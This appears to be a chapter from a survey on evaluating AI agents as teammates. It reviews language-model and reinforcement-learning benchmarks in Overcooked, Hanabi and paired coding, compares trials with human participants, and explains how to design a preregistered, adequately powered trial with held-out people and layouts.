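A cook who completes all eight required actions but takes 12 actions in total scores 0.81 instead of 1. The same formula shows whether a request or a response moved the task forward. One measure counts how often an agent asks its partner for the right thing, and another counts how often it responds correctly.

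The table gives success rates in percent for some of the models, each playing with a copy of itself.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 94 | 86 | 68 | 34 | 2 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 88 | 76 | 56 | 22 | 4 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (July 2024) | 70 | 42 | 22 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| o1-mini (September 2024) | 70 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

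DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) did best overall but used 18.6 times as much text as GPT-4o. Even its performance fell sharply on harder tasks, while ten human participants did well at every level with ten seconds per step to think and talk. Most of the larger models were better at responding to requests than at making them. The published version (November 2025) covers 13 models, and Sun and colleagues again conclude that the models understand the goal but are poor at taking the initiative and adapting.

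Sun and colleagues describe the drop from level 4 onwards as a collapse. Part of it would occur even if the models handled every joint action equally well. Suppose a team gets each joint action right 90% of the time and can't recover from a mistake. It will complete 81% of tasks with two such actions but only 35% of tasks with ten. At 99% per action, it would complete 90% of the ten-action tasks. A modest improvement in reliability can therefore greatly increase success on long tasks, which is one reason results like these go out of date so quickly. Sun and colleagues also found that models made the same request less reliably when it came later in a task, so compounding errors don't explain the whole drop.

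Another experiment suggests that some of the failures were avoidable. The researchers compared which parts of the instructions two Qwen2.5 models attended to in successful and failed attempts. In failed attempts, the models attended too much to the recipe and too little to the rules for working together. When the researchers shifted the models' attention towards the successful pattern, performance improved by 35% to 64% on attempts that had failed and barely changed on those that had succeeded. They kept the random seeds the same, so the improvement wasn't due to a lucky second try.

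The 30 tasks also cover only six workflows, because all the tasks at one level follow the same workflow with different ingredients. More tasks of the same kind would add little, as was the case with the generated kitchens that reused five wall patterns.

### Two coding agents on one job

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests cooperation in programming, a job that language models already do. Two copies of a model each add one feature to the same program. They work in separate copies of the code and can message each other, but cannot see each other's edits. The benchmark then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if every test passes. For comparison, a single agent works on both features alone.

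| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 48% | 28% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 47% | 26% | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 (October 2025) | 36% | 14% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B (July 2025) | 22% | 13% | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct (July 2025) | 6% | 5% | 27% |

(These percentages come from the published counts of solved tasks. The paper's abstract puts the average loss at 30%, and its main text puts the loss for the leading models at around 50%.)

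Messages made almost no difference to success. GPT-5 pairs solved 27.9% of the tasks with messages and 27.9% without. The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on communication, which reduced conflicting edits. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, conflicts occurred in 29% of cases, compared with 51% otherwise. But agreeing on who edits which lines doesn't ensure that the two features work together. In one case, the agents divided up the lines but still failed because they never discussed which values their code should use.

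To find out why pairs failed, the researchers read the records of 50 failed attempts. In 42% of them, an agent heard its partner's plan but worked as if the partner's code wouldn't exist. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised, and in 26% communication broke down, for example because a question went unanswered. With only 50 cases, the order of these causes is uncertain. Successful pairs more often made specific commitments that left little room for misunderstanding, such as which agent would edit which lines.

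The comparison with a single agent is useful because both conditions involve the same work, but it doesn't isolate social skill. The single agent knows both features and sees all the code, while each member of a pair can't see its partner's code and has to rely on messages about it. People would probably do worse in pairs under these conditions too. Khatua and colleagues contrast their result with human teams, but they didn't give the tasks to people, and software developers can normally look at each other's work. The documentation for CooperBench now describes an optional shared code repository, so reports of future scores need to state whether the agents could use it.

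To limit contamination, the researchers avoided software that appears in two well-known coding benchmarks, rewrote the original feature descriptions, wrote additional features themselves and hid the tests from the agents. But each group of features still starts from a real, public change to popular software, which a model may have seen. Remembering that change would probably help both the single agent and the pair, so the gap between their scores is more trustworthy than either score.

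The 652 tasks come from only 34 groups of features in 12 software libraries. Every possible pair within a group counts as a task, so a group of 12 features yields 66 tasks. Two libraries, Jinja and Click, supply 38% of the tasks. The confidence intervals treat the tasks as independent, so they understate how much the results could change with other software.

### Hanabi with different instructions

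Ramesh and colleagues tested 17 language models in Hanabi with teams of two to five players. Each model played with copies of itself, for ten games at each team size. The researchers tried three sets of instructions. The shortest described the current state of the game. A longer version added strategy advice and a list, worked out by the game software, of what each card could still be. In the third, the models had to track this information themselves in notes they passed on to their next turn.

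The best models averaged about 15 to 18 points out of 25. With the longer instructions, Grok-3-mini (February 2025) scored 18.0 in three-player games and 17.4 in four-player games. Compared with the shortest instructions, the longer ones raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 4.4 points but lowered Claude Sonnet 3.7's by 4.1. When the models had to keep their own notes, o3 (April 2025) scored about 1.2 points lower than with the longer instructions, and o4-mini (also April 2025) scored about 3.7 points lower.

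These scores aren't comparable with those from the public test that uses human proxies. In that test, a team that makes three wrong plays scores zero, whereas Ramesh and colleagues let it keep its points. Scores also depend on the set-up, even under the same scoring rule. An earlier benchmark reported 6 points for DeepSeek-R1 in two-player games, while Ramesh and colleagues report 14.2. They suspect that unstable test procedures have led researchers to underestimate language models.

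Ramesh and colleagues also tested one pair of models in mixed teams. With the note-keeping instructions, teams of only Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9 points and teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok-3-mini and the rest o4-mini scored in between. In five-player games, the single stronger player raised the score by about 1.7 points. They contrast this with reinforcement learning agents, whose scores often collapse with unfamiliar partners.

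A likely reason is that the models had few private conventions that could clash. In two-player games, they score lower than even off-belief learning agents that take every hint literally. Players at this level lose most of their points through ordinary mistakes, so a partner that makes fewer mistakes helps, whatever conventions it uses. The result covers only one pair and may not hold for stronger models that rely more on what hints imply beyond their literal meaning.

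### What a pass or a failure is worth

A high score on one of these suites is weak evidence of general social ability, even when the partners and details are new. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) tested models from three families on an extended version of Collab-Overcooked, in which some kitchens let either cook finish alone. Teams with high success rates often repeated actions needlessly, answered requests late or not at all, and relied on an automatic checker to correct them. Results also depended strongly on which model took which role. Measuring only success in one pairing would not have revealed any of this.

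Tests with a wider range of partners are becoming available. *CollabBench* (2026) puts language models into cooperative games with different kinds of simulated players. These players need the same checks as other stand-ins for people.

The opposite mistake is to treat one generation's failure as a lasting limit. Qwen3-4B-Instruct (August 2025), a small open model, averaged about 5 points in Hanabi. Ramesh and colleagues trained it on roughly 6,000 examples of moves rated by a language model, and its average rose by 7.5 points, to within about three points of o4-mini. Its win rate also rose from about 61% to 72%, over 400 games, in a game it hadn't trained on, where ten players each guess a number and the guesses have to add up to a hidden total. The difference is too large to be chance, but it comes from one training run and one new game.

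None of these papers tested models released in autumn 2026, so their scores describe earlier systems. The subtitle of *CooperBench* is suitably careful in using the word "yet" when it rules out coding agents as teammates. But Khatua and colleagues also expect the lack of social intelligence to remain a fundamental barrier until developers work on it explicitly. Results from five models from the same year can't establish that. Researchers would need to test successive model generations in the same way and find that coding skill improved while the loss from sharing work stayed the same.

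Anyone who runs such a comparison should retest at least one older model alongside the new ones. If its score differs from the published figure, changes in the instructions, scoring or software have probably made the test easier or harder, and the newer models' scores can't be compared directly with the old ones. Each comparison also needs new tasks, because a later model may have trained on the published ones and on other models' attempts at them.

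## What trials with real people have found

Researchers use artificial partners and human proxies because trials with people are slow and expensive. But people adapt to an agent as they play, which most of these substitutes can't do. People also form an opinion of the agent, so trials with them usually report both the team's score and what the players thought of the agent.

### Fictitious co-play with 114 people

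Strouse and colleagues introduced fictitious co-play in 2021 as a way to train partners for people without using any human data. It has two stages:

1. Train 32 agents in self-play from different seeds and save three versions of each: the untrained network, the agent when it reaches half its final score, and the finished agent.
2. Freeze all 96 versions and train the main agent to play well with them.

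Partners trained from different seeds follow different conventions, and their earlier versions play like less skilled partners. Because the frozen partners can't learn, the main agent has to do all the adapting. When paired with a human proxy, an agent trained without the earlier versions delivered 4.7 soups per game, compared with 10.6 for the full method.

Strouse and colleagues recruited 114 people through Prolific, a website for paid studies. The participants played in versions of the five original Overcooked kitchens, with agents from every method in random order. After every two games, they said which of their last two partners they preferred and how strongly. A direct comparison helps because some people give every partner high marks.

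The other three methods were self-play, training a population of agents together, and training with a model that imitates human play, as in the first Overcooked experiment. People scored significantly higher with the fictitious co-play agents than with any of the others, and strongly preferred them.

The win over the human-model agents is limited evidence because their training partner was a model built from very little human data. Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games between people in each kitchen and used half of this data for the model, the equivalent of two or three games per kitchen. Carroll and colleagues had used six to eight. The trial shows that training with varied artificial partners can beat training with such a model, but a better model might have closed the gap.

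### Rule-based and learned partners in Hanabi

Other-Play was designed for coordination with strangers, but it did poorly with people in a Hanabi trial. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu and colleagues compared an Other-Play agent with SmartBot, a hand-written program. The teams' scores were similar, but people preferred SmartBot. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports that the highest average a rule-based agent had reached with people was 15 points, and that pairs of people on Hanab Live averaged 17.

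A trial with one rule-based agent and one learned agent can't show that people prefer rule-based partners in general, because any preference may come from the quirks of those two agents rather than their types. In 2025, Siu and colleagues ran a larger study with 241 people and eight agents. The table shows the agents' average scores with artificial partners.

| Agent | Type | With its own copies | With other kinds of AI |
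|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | Learned | 21.3 | 12.5 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | Learned | 23.4 | 14.8 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | Learned | 24.2 | 13.5 |
| Other-Play | Learned | 23.9 | 16.4 |
| Any-Play | Learned | 23.1 | 16.1 |
| SmartBot | Rule-based | 23.3 | 10.4 |
| HolmesBot | Rule-based | 20.7 | 6.2 |
| Random player | Rule-based | 1.2 | 1.6 |

Each person played four games with one agent and then four with another, without knowing which agents they were. The first game with each agent was for practice. Participants earned an extra dollar for every point of their average score. After each set of four games, they rated the agent on statements such as "I understand the bot's intentions". The researchers added up six of the answers to get a teamwork rating, on a scale the paper gives as 0 to 35.

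The off-belief agents received some of the highest ratings, so people can prefer learned partners to rule-based ones. The 2021 result was evidence about only one learned agent.

Even the original comparison was less clear the second time. In one place the paper calls the ratings of SmartBot and Other-Play comparable, but in an appendix it reports markedly lower ratings for Other-Play and Any-Play than for the other agents. The researchers also added HolmesBot, Other-Play and one of the off-belief agents late in the study, so comparisons with these agents partly compare earlier participants with later ones.

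A designer who chose an agent by its scores with other kinds of AI would have picked Other-Play or Any-Play. Both scored lower with people than the off-belief agents did, and people rated them lower. Bias against Any-Play is unlikely to explain its poor result, since one of the study's authors had helped develop it.

### Which measures predicted the ratings

Siu and colleagues then looked for measures that predict how people will rate an agent. The table leaves out the random player because it plays so badly that including it would inflate many of the correlations.

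| Measure | Correlation with teamwork rating |
|---|---|
| How strongly a player's move depends on the partner's previous move | 0.33 (fitted as a curve) |
| Variety of the agent's moves | 0.30 |
| Score with agents from other seeds (learned agents only) | 0.23 |
| Variety of pairs of move and response | 0.23 |
| Score with the person who gave the rating | 0.20 |
| How often the agent discards a card it knows is playable | −0.20 |
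| Score with its own copies | 0.17 |
| How often the agent plays a card it knows is playable | 0.17 |
| Score with other kinds of AI | 0.05 (not significant) |

None of these measures predicts ratings well. The strongest accounts for 11% of the variation in ratings (the square of its correlation), and the score with the person accounts for 4%. Siu and colleagues conclude that a team's score is a weaker guide to people's preferences than several measures that require no people.

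That comparison puts the human score at a disadvantage. The score comes from the few games that one person played with the agent, so it depends heavily on the luck of the cards, and such noise weakens a correlation. The measures from games between agents are averages over many games, which reduces this noise.

Those measures also have only one value per agent. Without the random player, each correlation rests on seven different values, or five where the measure covers only learned agents, but the significance tests treat hundreds of individual ratings as independent evidence. A curve with three adjustable numbers can also fit seven points closely by chance. A fairer test would compare each agent's average score when playing with people to its average rating. Both averages at least rank the off-belief agents above Other-Play and Any-Play.

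Participants could also press a button whenever they found a partner's move questionable. In 43% of the presses that followed a play, the agent already had enough information to identify the card as unplayable, and in 13% of those that followed a discard, it had enough to identify the card as playable. This is more direct evidence that obvious blunders annoy people, because each press refers to a particular move.

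The size of the effect on ratings is less certain. According to the fitted line, an agent that discarded playable cards in an additional 1% of its turns would be rated 9 points lower for teamwork. But apart from the random player, no agent did this in more than about 0.5% of its turns, so the estimate goes beyond the data.

### The highest score and the best ratings

In a 2025 Overcooked trial by Jha and colleagues, people gave their highest ratings to a different agent from the one that scored highest. The researchers recruited 80 people through Prolific, 40 each for Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, which they considered the two hardest of the five original kitchens. Each person played rounds of 200 time steps with the different kinds of agent in random order, and each round used an agent from a new seed. After every round, participants answered seven questions, including whether the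 agent adapted to them and how frustrating it was.

Teams scored highest with E3T agents, which had trained in the test kitchen with partly random partners. Teams with cross-environment cooperation (CEC) agents, which had trained across many generated kitchens but never in the test kitchen, scored nearly as high. Teams with CEC agents also scored significantly higher than teams with fictitious co-play agents that had trained in the test kitchen (p < .001).

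People rated the CEC agents the most adaptable and the least frustrating, and these agents also collided with people least often. But the version of CEC that rated significantly higher than E3T (p < .01) was the fine-tuned one, which had extra training in the test kitchen. The evidence that people preferred agents new to the kitchen over E3T is therefore weaker than the paper's summary suggests.

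Jha and colleagues suggest that the CEC agents go along with what a person is doing, which loses points when the person has a poor plan. They also noticed that these agents moved out of people's way even when this slowed the cooking. The low collision count fits this explanation, but it doesn't show good teamwork by itself, because an agent that stood in a corner all game would also rarely collide with anyone.

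The trial also included self-play and fictitious co-play agents that had trained in a different kitchen from the one where they played with people. People could not make up for the agents' lack of experience, so the teams did badly. Participants consistently rated these agents the most frustrating. Fictitious co-play had won the 2021 trial, so an agent that works well with people in one kitchen may not do so in another.

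E3T got its top score in a kitchen it had trained on, while the CEC agents were working in one they had not trained on. E3T scored zero in the generated kitchens that Jha and colleagues used for their simulations, so it would probably also have done poorly with people in an unfamiliar kitchen, but nobody tested this.

### Two trials from 2026

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported a similar trial with 73 people from Prolific. Each person played six games of 200 steps in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit, one for each of six methods, in random order. For every game, the software picked one of eight agents trained by that method, so the result did not depend on one lucky seed.

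Cross-environment co-play (CECP), which varies both the partners and the kitchens, scored significantly higher than the other five methods: fictitious co-play, CEC, MEP, CoMeDi and PACE. MEP and CoMeDi train an agent with partners that learned to behave differently from each other, and PACE rewards an agent for finding out what kind of partner it has. People also rated CECP the most adaptable, the least frustrating and the least likely to get in their way.

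Other evidence supports the adaptability rating. In one Coordination Ring situation, the top pot already holds two of the three onions it needs and the pot on the right holds one. With a well-trained artificial partner, a CECP agent put its onion in the nearer pot on the right and relied on its partner to help fill it. With a poorly trained partner, it was more likely to go to the top pot, so that at least one soup would start cooking. The researchers could also estimate a partner's skill from the agent's internal activity. For human partners, these estimates loosely matched their reported experience with the game.

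The trial didn't include E3T, the method that had scored highest in the same two kitchens a year earlier. So the trial shows that CECP beats CEC with people, but not that CECP beats every known method in those kitchens.

Kang and colleagues included E3T in their trial of state blocking, a method that trains the main agent with partners that avoid randomly chosen states. Forty people each played 35 one-minute games, one with each of seven methods in each of the five original kitchens. They didn't know which method they were playing with, and the researchers balanced the order across participants. State blocking had the highest score in every kitchen (p < .001), the fewest collisions per delivery and the highest rating for how well the partner and the person coordinated.

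Because collisions are counted per delivery, an agent can't score well by standing aside. A team that delivers little gets a bad result even with few collisions. The trial does have weaknesses. Kang and colleagues had tuned their method separately for each of the five test kitchens. By the end, each participant had also played in every kitchen seven times and with every method five times, so the averages partly reflect experienced play rather than first meetings.

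### Why the trials don't produce one ranking

The table summarises the four Overcooked trials. The last two columns give the method with the best result.

| Trial | People | Kitchens | Main rivals | Highest score | Best ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strouse and colleagues | 114 | 5 | Self-play, joint population, human model | Fictitious co-play | Fictitious co-play |
| Jha and colleagues | 80 | 2 | Self-play, fictitious co-play, E3T | E3T | CEC and its fine-tuned version |
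| Zhang and colleagues | 73 | 2 | Fictitious co-play, MEP, CoMeDi, PACE, CEC | CECP | CECP |
| Kang and colleagues | 40 | 5 | Self-play, fictitious co-play, MEP, E3T, GAMMA, CEC | State blocking | State blocking |

(GAMMA creates training partners with a generative model of how partners behave.)

In all four trials, the team's own new method came first on score, ratings or both. *PECAN* (Lou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) also reports that its method, which trains an agent with random mixtures of other agents' policies, did best in all its Overcooked tests, with both human proxies and real people. Newer methods may well be better, but designers also know their own method best, spend more time tuning it and are more likely to publish a win. The E3T result is more convincing because another team's method won.

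The same method can also differ from one trial to the next. Fictitious co-play won in 2021 but lost all three later trials. The version tested by Strouse and colleagues had trained with 96 partners, while the one tested by Kang and colleagues had trained with 30 and used a different learning algorithm. Some of the method's decline may come from these changes rather than from better rivals.

No trial has compared CECP with state blocking. Even where the trials overlap, scores are hard to combine because the games differ in length and the participants differ in experience. The results support comparisons within each trial, but they don't show which current method works best with people.

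### A trial outside the kitchen

*On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (Yu, Kasumba and colleagues, 2024) tested fictitious co-play and MEP in a different game. A person and an agent move around an eight-by-eight grid with four goals. Each player can reach two of them, one marked with a star and one with a triangle. The players can't talk to each other, and they earn points as a team if both end up at the same shape without colliding.

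The researchers' own agent takes into account what its moves suggest to the person. It assumes that people judge which goal *g* an agent is heading for by asking how likely its moves would be for each goal:

$$\text{belief}(g) \propto \text{prior}(g) \times \prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid s_t, g)$$

Here *s* is the situation and *a* is the agent's move at step *t*. The prior is how likely the person thought each goal was before the agent moved, and π is how the person expects someone with that goal to behave. An agent that uses this model can steer the team by making its goal obvious early, so the person has time to follow.

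Nearly 1,000 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk took part in three experiments, the last of which paired people with different agents. The agent that modelled people's beliefs did significantly better than fictitious co-play, MEP and agents that ignored those beliefs.

This result also bears on the 2021 win over human models, because whether human data helps may depend on how much of it the designers have. For their first experiment, Yu and colleagues built their model of human behaviour from recordings of 190 people playing 30 games each. Strouse and colleagues had recorded five games per kitchen. The two games also differ in many other ways.

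### New people in the same two kitchens

Together, the trials by Jha and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues involved 153 people but only two kitchens, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. They provide a lot of evidence about how people get on with these agents in those kitchens, but little about other kitchens. Adding participants, like adding training seeds, does not reduce the uncertainty about how results vary between kitchens.

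To see how large that is, suppose a new method beats an old one by 40 points in one kitchen and by 20 in another, and that enough people took part to make both figures exact. The average lead is 30 points. If the two kitchens were a random sample, the 95% interval for the average lead over all kitchens would be

$$30 \pm 12.7 \times \frac{14.1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 30 \pm 127$$

With five kitchens and the same spread between them, the interval would be 30 ± 18. It would be much narrower than with two kitchens because two values give almost no information about how much kitchens vary.

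These two kitchens are useful tests because agents differ more there than in Asymmetric Advantages, where even self-play agents cooperate well with strangers. Reusing them also makes it easier to compare new results with old ones. But they are the hardest kitchens, so a method that leads on average there may have little or no advantage in easier ones.

Both kitchens were new to the CEC and CECP agents, but not to the researchers who designed the methods. Using a kitchen that the designers first see after finishing their agent would solve this problem, but recruiting new participants doesn't.

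The trial by Kang and colleagues is better evidence of a consistent lead because it covers all five original kitchens, but the researchers had tuned state blocking on those same kitchens.

### The case for scores and the case for ratings

Score is the obvious main outcome because it measures what the team was asked to do. It means the same for every participant, and anyone with a recording of the game can check it. It also guards against overrating agents that are pleasant but unhelpful. If a polite agent stays out of the way while the person does all the cooking, the person may rate it highly, but the team will deliver fewer soups.

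A score doesn't show how hard the person had to work for it, though. Two teams may both deliver four soups, even if the person on one team spends the whole game dodging the agent and correcting its mistakes. In a kitchen like Counter Circuit, where one cook can make soup alone, a fast agent that ignores its partner could outscore one that cooperates.

Ratings can reveal this hidden effort. They also matter because people may stop using an assistant they find frustrating, however good the results. People's preferences are the most direct evidence for a claim that they would choose to work with an agent.

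But ratings depend on the questions, and nearly every team writes its own. Kang and colleagues used a single statement about coordination. The Jha and Zhang teams also asked whether the agent's actions were human-like, which isn't the same as being a good partner. Asking many questions also makes a false positive more likely. With seven statements and five rival methods, Zhang and colleagues had 35 possible comparisons, and about two of them would reach p < .05 by chance if the methods were equally good. Participants' ratings may also partly reflect the score they just achieved, so when the two agree, they may not be fully independent evidence.

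Standard questionnaires would make ratings easier to compare. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) develops scales to measure how cooperative a partner seems and how much the pair feels like a team, using data from 409 people in three studies. In one study, 94 people each played two rounds of Hanabi with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with a learned agent.

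Without a human partner for comparison, a trial can show that people do better with one agent than with another, but not whether either agent is close to a person. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* includes this comparison in Overcooked, where people paired with an expert human averaged 3.25. Only the agents trained with the paper's own method beat that average. The result depends on how good the expert was and how well the expert adapted to strangers, so "human-level" here means the level of one kind of human partner in one kitchen.

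Score is the better main outcome for testing whether an agent helps people get more done, and ratings are better for testing whether people like working with it. To show that one agent is a better partner overall, a trial would need to find a clear lead on one outcome and no meaningful loss on the other. CECP and state blocking meet this standard against the rivals in their own trials. CEC doesn't meet it against E3T, because its ratings were better but its score was lower.

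## Designing a credible trial with held-out people

The designers in all four Overcooked trials knew the test kitchens before they finished their agents. Researchers can avoid this by finishing their agents before they learn which kitchens the test will use. For example, suppose a team wants to show that people cook better with agents trained by its new method than with agents trained by an older one.

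### State the claim and freeze the agents

The team starts by writing down the claim, because the claim determines what the team has to sample. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines for randomised trials of AI with people, includes a template for stating a finding in one sentence. The sentence should give the population, the task, the comparison, the effect size with its confidence interval and the study period, and mark where further evidence is needed. For this team, the core of the sentence could be "In kitchens from this generator, adults recruited online scored X points more in their first game with a new agent than with an old one."

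To claim that an agent is as good as a human partner, researchers also need to set a margin, such as one soup per game, within which they will count the two as equal. Otherwise, a trial too small to detect a difference would seem to confirm the claim. Readers should be suspicious if an abstract refers to people and kitchens in general but the methods section describes one group of students and two kitchens.

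Next, the team freezes the agents by saving the trained networks, the code that runs them, the input format and the speed at which they act. It can also publish a cryptographic hash of the files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. With a language model, freezing means using a fixed, dated version. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers who had run trials of language models with people, and the researchers described models changing during a study as one of the problems. Speed matters because an agent with superhuman reflexes can earn points that have nothing to do with cooperation. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) therefore limited its agents to the rate at which people can act. A missing version or date suggests that the team did not freeze its agents, as does using slightly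 different agents for the simulated and human results, which happened in the first Overcooked experiment.

Freezing is harder if the older method trains a separate agent for each kitchen, as fictitious co-play normally does. Such agents fail in new kitchens, so the team can freeze the method's training code and settings, then run them without tuning once the test kitchens are known. Jha and colleagues' software runs 10 million steps a minute on one graphics processor, so a run of 3 billion steps takes about five hours, and 50 kitchens take about 250 hours. Fictitious co-play takes longer because it also has to train a pool of partners. A win for the new method would be convincing, because only the old agents would have trained in the test kitchens. A loss could be due to the new agents' trouble with either the unfamiliar kitchens or the partners.

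### Draw the layouts after the freeze

After the freeze, someone outside the team samples the test layouts from a source the team described in advance. If the source is a generator, the team publishes its rules and sets its random seed with a number nobody could have known before the freeze, such as the result of a later lottery. Since agents may depend on familiar wall patterns, it is useful to add a second source, such as kitchens designed by people who have never seen the agents play. The Hanabi challenge protects its hidden partners by giving each entrant a single run, and a hidden set of kitchens needs a similar rule.

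Before the tested agents play in the new kitchens, the outsider checks that each kitchen is solvable and notes whether one cook could make soup there alone. Dropping a kitchen at this point is harmless if the rule for doing so was public, but dropping it after seeing scores would bias the result. The usual sign that researchers skipped the draw is that the test kitchens have familiar names. Another is that the paper gives the number of kitchens tested but not the number drawn.

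### Recruit people who are new to the agents

The team recruits only people whose play did not train the agents or the human proxies that the designers used for tuning. It excludes designers, colleagues and lab members. It also excludes anyone who took part in its pilot studies, since they may already know how the agents play.

The sample should include people at every skill level the claim covers. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, consider people's skill at working with AI a particularly important source of confusion in such tests. An agent that suits practised players may be useless to a beginner. Zhang and colleagues recruited people aged 19 to 72, but half were under 29, and You and colleagues recruited 20 people from a local student community. To make a claim about beginners, a team has to reserve places for them, for instance a third of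 the sample. It should also ask participants about their gaming experience and record each of them playing a solo game before assigning partners. If a paper reports how many people took part but not their age or experience, readers cannot tell whom the result covers.

### Plan the session

The team trains 20 agents per method, each from a new seed. Every person meets one agent from each method, and every agent meets the same number of people, as in the trial that Simmons and colleagues are planning. If a paper refers to "the agent" in the singular, or reports the seed that had the best test scores, its result may describe one lucky training run.

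Each person plays in one kitchen. After a tutorial and the solo game, they play one game with each of four partners in random order:

- an agent from the new method
- an agent from the old method
- a scripted cook that follows a simple rule, such as carrying onions to the nearest pot that isn't full
- another participant

Participants in Zhang and colleagues' study completed a tutorial, six games and the questionnaires in a median of 34 minutes, so a session like this fits into about half an hour.

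The solo game shows whether a partner adds anything, except in kitchens where nobody can finish a soup alone. The scripted cook shows whether training was worthwhile. A good team score isn't enough to show this, because even a player pressing random buttons can get one with skilled partners. The games between two participants show what ordinary strangers achieve. A trial that compares only trained agents can rank them, but it can't show whether they are all worse than the scripted cook.

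The order of partners should be random because people improve during the session. If everyone met the partners in the same order, or the new agent always came last, practice could explain the new agent's lead. With only four partners, the team can also make sure that each appears equally often in each position. To keep expectations from affecting the ratings, the software gives the partners neutral labels. Simmons and colleagues will use colours, so that people can rank the agents afterwards without knowing which method each one uses. The team can truthfully tell participants that a partner may be a person or a program.

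The main analysis uses only the first game each person plays with each agent. Later games measure how well the pair does once the person has learned the agent's habits, and are worth reporting separately. A paper that averages over many rounds, or treats the first game as practice, does not measure how well the agent plays with strangers.

An even stricter analysis would use only the first partner each person met, before they had experience of any other. This is less precise because it compares different people with each other, so differences in skill no longer cancel out. Suppose skill varies between people with a standard deviation of 60 points. If 50 people start with each kind of partner, this variation alone would give the difference between two methods a standard error of 12 points. In the full comparison, where all 200 people play with both methods, variation between people would contribute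 only about 2 points, assuming one method's lead over the other varies between people with a standard deviation of 30 points. The stricter analysis is therefore better used as a check than as the main result.

### Register the outcomes and the analysis

Before the first session, the team files its plan in a public registry that records the date. The plan names one main outcome, here the score in the first game with each agent, and lists all other outcomes as secondary. It also fixes the sample size, the statistical model and the rules for excluding people.

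Exclusions can change a result. In the first Overcooked trial, putting the removed games back weakened the main finding. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) reports data from 119 people, but it is unclear whether that count comes before or after filtering out inactive players and those who failed trap questions. The degrees of freedom in its tests correspond to about 86 people for team scores and about 64 for ratings of how fluent the teamwork felt. If 119 is the number before filtering, the score analysis left out more than a quarter of the participants and the ratings analysis nearly half. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends reporting every exclusion with its reason and running the analysis both with and without the excluded data.

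Registration also settles how many comparisons count. Simmons and colleagues will claim success only if their agent beats all three rivals, so they don't need to correct for multiple tests. They would need to if beating any one rival were enough. Without a dated plan, readers can't tell which rule a team chose in advance, or whether it tried other outcomes before the one in the abstract.

### How many people, layouts and seeds

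The lead of the new method over the old one will vary. Some people will get on better with the old agents, some kitchens will suit them, and some training runs will turn out badly. Suppose the lead has a standard deviation of 30 points across people, 55 across layouts and 20 across pairs of seeds, one from each method. These numbers are invented, although 55 is also roughly the spread of the self-play gaps in the five original kitchens. If we ignore interactions and the luck of individual games, the variance of the average lead is

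$$\text{variance} = \frac{900}{\text{people}} + \frac{3025}{\text{layouts}} + \frac{400}{\text{seeds}}$$

The standard error is its square root. The last column of the table gives the smallest true lead that a trial would detect four times out of five at p < .05, which is 2.8 standard errors.

| People | Layouts | Seeds per method | Variance from people | Variance from layouts | Variance from seeds | Standard error | Detectable lead |
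|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 2 | 6 | 11.3 | 1,512.5 | 66.7 | 39.9 | 112 |
| 800 | 2 | 6 | 1.1 | 1,512.5 | 66.7 | 39.8 | 111 |
| 80 | 20 | 6 | 11.3 | 151.3 | 66.7 | 15.1 | 42 |
| 80 | 20 | 20 | 11.3 | 151.3 | 20.0 | 13.5 | 38 |
| 200 | 50 | 20 | 4.5 | 60.5 | 20.0 | 9.2 | 26 |

With two layouts, adding 720 people reduces the standard error by about a tenth of a point. Even an unlimited number of people would leave it at 39.7. Spreading the original 80 people over 20 layouts, with four people per layout instead of 40, reduces it to 15.1 with the same number of sessions.

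At 20 points a soup, the trial with two layouts could reliably detect only a lead of five or six soups per game. The largest trial in the table could detect a lead of less than one and a half soups. Detecting a lead of a single soup would take about 80 people, 100 layouts and 50 seeds. (The figures for two layouts are optimistic, because they assume that the team knows the true spread between layouts.)

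Luck in individual games adds a fourth term, which does shrink with more people. If luck contributed a standard deviation of 60 points to each person's comparison of the two agents, the standard error with 80 people would rise from 15.1 to 16.6 with 20 layouts, and from 39.9 to 40.4 with two. A team can replace these invented values with estimates from a pilot, provided the pilot uses different people and layouts from the trial.

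### The matching statistical model

A mixed-effects model estimates the average lead and the variation around it at the same time. It contains fixed effects, which are the quantities the team wants to know, and random effects, which describe how people, layouts and agents differ. For the two methods, the model is

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x + \gamma g + (u_{0i} + u_{1i}x) + (w_{0l} + w_{1l}x) + v_k + \varepsilon$$

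Here *y* is the score of person *i* with agent *k* in layout *l*. The variable *x* is ½ for the new method and −½ for the old one, so β₁ is the new method's average lead. The game's position in the session is *g*, and γ measures improvement with practice.

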